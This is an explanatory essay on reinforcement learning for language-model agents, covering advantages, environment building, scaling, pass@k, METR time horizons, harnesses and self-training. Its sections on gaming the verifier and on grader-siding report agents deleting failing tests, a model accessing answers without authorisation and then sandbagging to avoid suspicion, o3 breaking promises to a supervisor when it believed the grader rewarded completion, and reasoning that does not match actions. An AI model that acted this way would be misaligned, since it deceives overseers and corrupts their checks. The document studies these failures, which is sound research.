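If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often with hard tasks. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). With groups of 64, the figure drops to 53%, but each group takes eight times as much compute.

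Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves sometimes. Barber and Denain surveyed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training tasks, and reported the answers in Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Khatri and colleagues dropped mathematics problems at a 90% pass rate, which raised the accuracy the model could eventually reach. A good collection also includes some tasks that are still too hard, because they become useful as the model improves.

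Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. Among eight rollouts, a single success gets an advantage of +2.65, and a single failure gets −2.65. The division can also magnify small reward adjustments, such as a penalty for long answers. If all eight rollouts solve the task but one is slightly too long and gets 0.99 instead of 1, its advantage is again −2.65, as if it had been the only failure. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, leaves out the division for this reason when training its coding agent Composer, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Khatri and colleagues found little difference between the variants on mathematics problems.

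### When a rollout has hundreds of steps

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. If a task needs 200 correct steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds in 13% of rollouts. At 97% per step, it succeeds in 0.2%, and fewer than one in 50 groups of eight rollouts contains a success. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but a small difference in reliability can still determine whether the model learns anything from a long task.

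Developers also can't easily tell which steps deserve the credit. Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the rollout, including the summaries the agent writes when its context fills up. If an agent makes 199 sensible decisions and then deletes the wrong file, the update makes all 200 less likely. The errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, because sensible decisions appear more often in successes than in failures, but longer rollouts need more of this averaging. Developers could score the intermediate steps instead, but for real software they seldom know in advance which steps are right.

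Another difficulty is that some rollouts take far longer than others, so hardware sits idle if the system waits for the slowest. Both Cursor and Khatri and colleagues therefore use one group of machines to generate rollouts while another updates the weights and sends them over, even in the middle of a rollout. The early part of a rollout then comes from a slightly older model than the one that learns from it. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the updates run up to eight steps ahead. This method reached about the same final accuracy as working in batches, with much less compute.

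Cursor gives each agent a virtual machine with a full set of programming tools and a browser. One of its clusters can start more than 500 of these machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands at once. The system saves snapshots of unfinished rollouts so that a crash doesn't destroy a long piece of work.

The model's own tokens may still be the largest expense. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, cost $480 per task, or $2,400 if the task is used five times in research and production. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that buyers should pay for good ones. A company with its own hardware also probably pays less than $15 per million tokens. Even so, compute could easily cost more than the task itself, which usually sells for $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain.

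### Building environments

An RL environment is the setting the model acts in, including its tools, files and any simulated applications. A task adds an instruction and a verifier. One imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

Much of the raw material for coding tasks comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the team behind the SWE-rebench benchmark turned this material into tasks automatically. The team started with 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 projects and kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. The system then ran the tests before and after the programmer's fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing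 test passed after it, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the number of proposed changes.

Developers can get more training tasks from each project by adding bugs to working code, for example by swapping the two branches of an if-statement, and keeping the bugs that break a test. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Models can also write whole environments.

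Training environments for office work take more effort to build. Companies build imitations of shopping sites for about $20,000 each, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Specialists in finance, medicine or law then design the tasks and the scoring. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that benchmarks for agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred handmade tasks, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train one.

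Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hard part was maintaining quality as the number of tasks grew. Contractors may use a language model to do their work, cloned websites are often full of bugs, and it takes many attempts to write a verifier that a model can't fool. Money does not seem to be the main limit. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion.

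### Returns to more RL compute

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether the result of a long RL run can be predicted from its beginning. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems. They described the pass rate R after an amount of compute C with

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling (not the advantage in this formula), C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how quickly it approaches the ceiling. With B at 2, close to their estimate for their best recipe, ScaleRL, a run achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times.

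The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the forecast closely. They also found that a recipe that does better early on can level off at lower performance. For example, letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but led to better final results.

The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one kind of problem. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute. Khatri and colleagues used only mathematics and code problems, with no tools or sandboxes, and left agents to future work. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested other mixtures of problems and found that such curves were less reliable for some mixtures and tests than for others.

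For agents, the clearest public figures come from Cursor. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled RL twentyfold on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. RL and other post-training took more compute than the original pretraining. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from early 2025, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The scores below are percentages from Cursor's technical report, and CursorBench consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers.

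| Model | How Cursor made it | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | First version | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | Twentyfold RL on the same pretrained model | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI's model, the starting point for Composer 2 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | More pretraining on code, then RL | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

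With twenty times as much RL, Composer 1.5 scored 6 to 9 points higher. If every tenfold increase in RL has the same effect, each one adds about 5 to 7 points, which is a real gain but takes much more compute. Some of the improvement may have another cause, because Composer 1.5 was also trained to summarise its own context.

Composer 2 improved more, but Cursor changed the starting model, the pretraining and the RL together. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, the test closest to its training tasks, and 9 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot AI, using its own harness, reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Against that score, Composer 2's gain would be less than one point. Cursor's method therefore seems to have mainly improved Composer 2 on the kind of work it trained on.

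Chess lets researchers vary pretraining and RL separately. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and applied RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the loss after pretraining closely predicted the models' ranking after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL.

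The best way to split compute between pretraining and RL depended on the total budget. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. RL on a poorly pretrained model wasted compute, but once the model was good enough, further pretraining helped less and less. The researchers saw the same link between pretraining and RL in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics. Cursor likewise found that more pretraining on code led to higher rewards after an identical RL run. These results suggest that RL amplifies the benefits of good pretraining but can't replace it.

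### New abilities or better use of old ones

A model that solves more problems after RL may have learned something new, or it may just have become more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

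For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is 92%. After RL, the model might solve 60% of the problems every time and the rest never, so both scores are 60%. RL has raised the model's success rate on a single attempt thirtyfold, but the model now solves fewer of the problems when it has 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models matched or overtook their RL-trained versions when both had enough attempts. They concluded that RL only draws out reasoning the models already learned in pretraining. Other researchers found that RL produced large gains, even with many attempts per problem, on artificial puzzles that rarely appear in pretraining data. Neither group could check what the models had seen in pretraining, so the results were hard to compare.

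In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) solved this by controlling all the data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Then they applied RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

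On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever range of problems was used for training. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128 on problems with 11 to 20, by up to 42%. These training problems were just beyond what the model had learned in pretraining, but it could still solve some of them. So both sides of the dispute were right about the problems they had studied.

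RL also depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. The researchers set some problems in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how often it appeared in the pretraining data. When two-operation examples from the second context made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL on both contexts did not help the model in the second. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, because RL could teach it to combine what it had learned from the simple examples.

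A stage of ordinary next-token training between pretraining and RL also helped. With total compute fixed, this stage plus RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for next-token training worked best on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while using most of it for RL worked best on problems far beyond that range.

The chess models' pass@1 rose throughout RL, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. These effects partly cancelled out in pass@16. RL also taught the models to consider more alternatives rather than to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

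Cheng and colleagues found the same mixture in ordinary language models. They trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the larger model before and after RL, and compared the methods used. After RL, the model used fewer different methods per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), yet 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers. Those methods weren't necessarily new, because a method that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

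Experiments can't fully settle whether RL gives a model new abilities, because the answer depends partly on how many attempts one allows. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so even an untrained one would eventually solve every task if given unlimited attempts. For agents, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% is in practice worth about as much as a new ability, because nobody can run a week-long project a thousand times and pick the best result. Variety in the model's attempts still matters, because if the model stops trying unusual methods, later training has less to reinforce. Cursor reports that Composer 2 avoided this problem, with both its average score and its best score over several attempts rising throughout RL.

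### Gaming the verifier

When a flawed verifier gives the wrong score, RL amplifies the mistake. If seven honest attempts at a task fail and an eighth passes by deleting the failing test, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Even if the update makes deleting tests only a little more likely, the next groups contain more examples of it, and the behavior can spread quickly. Exploiting a flawed verifier in this way is known as reward hacking.

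Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking. Coding agents have searched for a published solution or found the real fix in a project's later history. Developers can block each trick once they know about it, but a long task with a browser and a command line allows many more. Some cheating is deliberate and includes attempts to hide it. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a slightly worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

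A verifier that only checks the result can also reward bad reasoning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to name the best move in chess positions, and then trained with RL. The model played well, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. When it was instead trained on sequences of several moves before RL, it played about as well and its reasoning did match. This matters for anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning.

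Checking a model's steps helps when it's possible. Zhang and colleagues knew the correct solution to each of their arithmetic problems, so they could base 80% of the reward on the steps and 20% on the answer. Rewards that counted the steps improved pass@1 by 4 to 5% on the harder problems, and the models took fewer invalid shortcuts. For a real software project, someone would first have to decide what the correct steps are.

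### Tasks that are hard to check

Much of what people want from an agent can't be checked automatically. Even in programming, some solutions that pass the tests are much easier to maintain than others. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalises habits such as leaving to-do list items unfinished. It had to add more of these during training, when the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports steady gains from more RL, but also that the model overthinks and checks its own work too much.

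For work such as a legal memo, the usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert writes and another model applies. Rubrics extend RL to more kinds of work, but the verifier is now a model that can make mistakes, and training rewards the student model for exploiting those mistakes.

There is only weak evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics always improved mathematics, but on many other tests the same training data raised one model's scores and lowered the other's. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others. All the tests in Cheng and colleagues' study have a scoring rule, so they don't measure how well the skills transfer to work without one. METR found that its staff had no use for the evaluations that models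 designed, which suggests that this transfer is still limited.

### Models that side with the grader

A model can earn high rewards by following its developer's intentions or by learning to work out what the grader rewards, and its behaviour looks the same when the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to distinguish them. The researchers took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one RL run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbook pages in which the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and the other copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the size and direction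 of the gap show whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

They first tested this with harmless choices of coding style, such as two ways of writing a loop. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users and the company. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the company, without mentioning the grader, the gap changed little. RL had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, not to authority in general.

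The researchers then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it later found it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. If the model recognised that a test measured honesty, the result could therefore be misleadingly reassuring.

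The method seems to measure what it should. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests had a gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' blog post, reports that the gap changed much less in the cheating version of a second model, Kimi K2.5. That fits Redwood's view that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly. The o3 results come from a single training run, and they don't show how a finished product behaves after safety training.

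This tendency may be difficult to train away. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as one with good intentions, so the training update doesn't favour the second. More varied tasks may not help either, because guessing what the grader will reward is useful on every task, whereas a habit learned on a single kind of task can be useful only there. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If real models behave the same way, the variety that developers are paying for in new environments would also encourage reward-seeking.

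## Tools, harnesses and teams of agents at run time

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its results still depend on the harness and on how much inference compute it uses. An agent can reason for longer, make several attempts, or share the work with other agents. In METR's tests, changing the harness had little effect on the length of task an agent could complete, while newer models could complete tasks many times longer than older models could.

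### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a billing program crashes for customers who signed up on 29 February, and a user asks an agent to fix it. The harness sends the model this request and a description of the available tools, which can run commands and edit files. The model can only write text, so it writes a command that searches the project for the word "renewal". The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's context.

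The search finds three files, and the model opens the most likely one. A line in it adds one to the year without changing the day or month, which turns 29 February 2024 into 29 February 2025, a date that doesn't exist. Before changing anything, the model writes a short script that triggers the crash, so that it can check the fix later. It then changes the line to use 28 February in such cases and runs the project's tests. One of them fails, because a function in another file calculates the same date the old way. The model reads the error message, corrects that function and runs everything again. All the tests pass and the script no longer crashes. The model writes a short report without requesting another tool, so the harness ends the loop.

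The loop also ends if the agent reaches a token or time limit. In this example the model stops when the tests pass, so it may leave problems that the tests don't cover. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole and not just by an automatic check.

Long loops use many tokens because the model receives the whole transcript again at every step. If each of 10 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final transcript is 20,000 tokens long, but the model receives 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens in total. With 100 steps, the total is 10.1 million. Key-value caching avoids most of the repeated computation, and compaction keeps the transcript from growing indefinitely.

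### Three ways to spend inference compute

Longer reasoning helps most when each step depends on the one before. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. When the models had to answer immediately, even large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed on lists of more than six words. When models could write out intermediate working, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176.

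Making more attempts helps only if there is a way to pick out a good one. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time. A majority vote among three independent attempts is right only 35% of the time, because wrong answers are more common. If a test could identify a correct attempt, three attempts would succeed 78% of the time. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting brought only marginal improvements on their addition task.

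Repeated attempts at a task also have more similar outcomes than this calculation assumes. In METR's data, either every run succeeded or every run failed on 83% of the combinations of model and task. If runs were independent, this would have happened on about 60% of them, according to figures from Nguyen and Fithian cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). An agent that has failed a task five times will therefore probably fail it a sixth time.

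The remaining option is to run sub-agents in parallel. The main agent writes instructions for each sub-agent, which works in its own context window and returns a short report. In the bug fix, one sub-agent could look for every place that calculates a renewal date while another reads the tests.

A larger token budget does little for an agent that cannot use the extra tokens well. When METR (2026) raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens per run, the model's time horizon barely changed.

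### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't undo a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps at which its chance of success has fallen to s is

n = ln s / ln p

With p at 99%, half of all runs complete about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% the figure is about 138 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete, however low the rate already is. As Sinha and colleagues point out, progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially. For example, a rise from 99% to 99.5% would be hard to notice on a benchmark of single questions.

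Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, as in the bug fix, where a failing test exposed an incomplete change. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs four out of five, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and half of all runs go about 346 steps without any. Learning to repair mistakes can increase the length of tasks agents complete as much as learning to avoid them. But some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

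### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same model to METR's first set of results, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

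The constant-rate model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged that the model fitted the data about as well as METR's curve with one parameter instead of two, though this was not a formal statistical comparison. The model fitted people less well. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

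Later analyses fitted curves that let the failure rate change during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. Zhao reports values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the original hypothesis of a constant rate was probably wrong. If failure rates do fall, agents do better than a constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

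However, Zhao shows that this kind of data can't establish what happens within a task. If half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, the average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 58% at one hour would give 34% and 12% at the longer lengths. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall because the successes at longer lengths come almost entirely from easy tasks.

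If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that four runs of the same task all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task four times as long. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which that horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Under Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises during a task, whereas the earlier fits seemed to show it falling.

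Even this conclusion assumes that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are as hard as a complete four-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the average accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The longer version also needed longer lists in the prompt, which appeared to account for the largest part of the drop. The task was artificial, but the results are a good reason not to treat a long task as a short one with more steps added.

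### How one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues could measure directly how errors accumulated because they knew the right answer at every step. In one version of their test, the model received one word per turn and kept a running total, without any intermediate reasoning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Larger models lasted longer, even though later turns required no more knowledge than the first.

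To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models they tested were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, so length alone did them little harm. Models made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This fits how models learn in pretraining, where the best prediction after a series of mistakes may well be another mistake.

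Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were equally accurate whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong. This is possibly because RL had trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing the text. Removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the context may also have helped. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped too, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

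The addition task is much simpler than real work, with only one correct plan and no credit for repairing a mistake, but the researchers also found the effect on three more realistic agent benchmarks. Current agents usually reason before they act, so they are probably less prone to the effect than the models in the main experiment.

### The time-horizon record

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, combines all of these effects. These are some of the estimates since early 2025.

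| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 (corrected) | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The individual figures are rough. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 1 hour 15 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that readers should take such intervals literally. The table also mixes several versions of the task suite.

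METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite had measured human times, and METR noted that the trend depends on the mix of tasks. By May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

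In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved. It also misread some subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success to pursue. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

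The update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. As a rough check, growth from 59 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

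The update also includes more open-ended tasks. Models are improving on work that is hard to score, but they remain weaker at judgement. According to Newsroom America, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement matters in research because choosing a good question may be harder than running the experiment.

Corrections to the human times could move these estimates in either direction. METR's older estimates used only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Naam reports that in actual use, on OpenAI's internal work, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's results implied.

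An agent with a 27-hour horizon is also far from reliable. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about 23 minutes at 99%. The type of curve METR uses, with the average steepness of 0.6 from its 2025 data, gives about 8 minutes. An agent that completes a three-day project half the time may therefore still need someone to check its work on half-hour tasks.

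### Harness or model

METR chooses a harness for each model before the main test, so a published time horizon applies to the model and harness together. To find out how much the harness matters, METR compared its own harnesses with two commercial coding products, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as the models.

ReAct, METR's simplest harness, runs a basic loop in which the model takes one action and receives the result before taking the next. In the more elaborate Triframe, one sub-agent gives strategic advice before each action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated one. OpenAI's Codex also runs a simple loop, but has a better tool for editing files and much longer instructions. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main agent can start sub-agents to search a project or plan the next steps.

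METR gave each model the same token limit in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It then resampled the results many times and counted how often each harness did better. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, which slightly favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant. In preliminary measurements comparing METR's own two harnesses, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so the best harness may depend on the model.

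The transcripts suggest that the commercial products had no advantage because their developers built them mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run with no user to respond. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last of four planned steps that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the results.

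Horizon estimates are so uncertain that this comparison could miss a moderate difference, and both models date from 2025. METR's earlier tests of other Claude and GPT models also found no major improvement from the commercial harnesses. By contrast, the best horizon has grown roughly twelvefold since GPT-5, so the model matters far more than the harness on these tasks. The harness matters more when a task depends on something only the harness supplies. In the Slay the Spire games, for example, three harnesses with the same model had very different results, probably in part because they stored notes differently.

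OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is further evidence that strong results don't require an elaborate harness. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. For most problems, then, nobody divided the work into steps or guided the model through it. But a single prompt can start a very long computation, so the release doesn't show that the results took little compute.

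### Teams of agents

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one of them. Such work suits a team of agents, but dividing it doesn't by itself make success more likely. Suppose a project consists of ten separate repairs, and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. A single agent would get all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten agents working in parallel would finish sooner, but with the same chance of getting all ten right.

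Dividing the work helps much more if each part has its own test. If each repair gets up to three independent attempts, it succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the whole project succeeds 92% of the time. Repeating the whole project up to three times would succeed only 29% of the time and use about twice as many tokens on average. A single agent could get the same benefit by testing each repair before starting the next, so the improvement comes from the tests, not the number of agents.

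Sub-agents may also make fewer mistakes on each part because each one starts with a short context. In Zhao's tests, models were more accurate on the same steps when the whole task was shorter, and in Sinha and colleagues' tests, models did better when their own earlier errors weren't in the context. The recursive method of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab showed a similar gain when GPT-5 could send pieces of a long text to further model calls, but the comparison didn't control for the additional compute those calls used.

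METR tested harnesses under equal token limits. Triframe, which uses groups of advisers and raters, did slightly better than a single loop for GPT-5, and access to sub-agents in Claude Code made no difference for Opus 4.5. These results suggest that a team of agents adds little on METR's tasks, which are meant to be hard to split.

A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Agents that take turns on such a task must pass on that knowledge in writing. If each handover preserves a crucial detail 95% of the time, the detail survives ten handovers 60% of the time. Working in parallel is no better, because the later problems don't appear until someone has fixed the earlier ones. In the billing program, a failed test revealed the second faulty function only after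 the first had been repaired. An agent assigned to the second function's file from the start might have found nothing wrong, or chosen 1 March as the new date while the other agent chose 28 February.

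## Models that produce their own training data and rewards

An agent that attempts a task several times and keeps an attempt that passes a test gets better results, but only as long as it keeps making the extra attempts. Developers can make the improvement last by training the model on the attempts that passed. A model can also take over more of the training process by judging answers, writing problems or building whole environments. These methods have produced clear gains on tasks with checkable answers, but the gains tend to shrink from round to round, and a model that trains only on its own unchecked output gets worse.

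### Sample, check, train, repeat

The simplest version dates from 2022, when researchers introduced it as STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner):

1. The model writes several answers, with its reasoning, to each problem in a set.
2. A verifier checks the answers, and the training system discards the wrong ones.
3. The system trains the model on the answers that remain.
4. The improved model starts again at step 1.

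Discarding the wrong answers is called rejection sampling. The whole procedure is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which rejected answers have no direct effect on the update. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes it as still central to training on a model's own reasoning.

Easy problems can dominate the resulting data. If the model attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves 90% of the time contributes about seven examples, while one it solves 5% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of contributing none. This is another reason to drop problems the model solves most of the time.

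The verifier may also accept bad reasoning. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It gets 20% + 80% / 4 = 40% right, so half of the accepted answers come with reasoning that doesn't support them.

### AI feedback

Many tasks have no known answer or test, so developers sometimes have a model score the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model compared answers according to written principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) used one model to both write and judge answers, so that training could improve both abilities.

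A model that grades its own work is likely to miss its mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite research in which rewards based on a model's confidence reinforced the errors it was most confident about.

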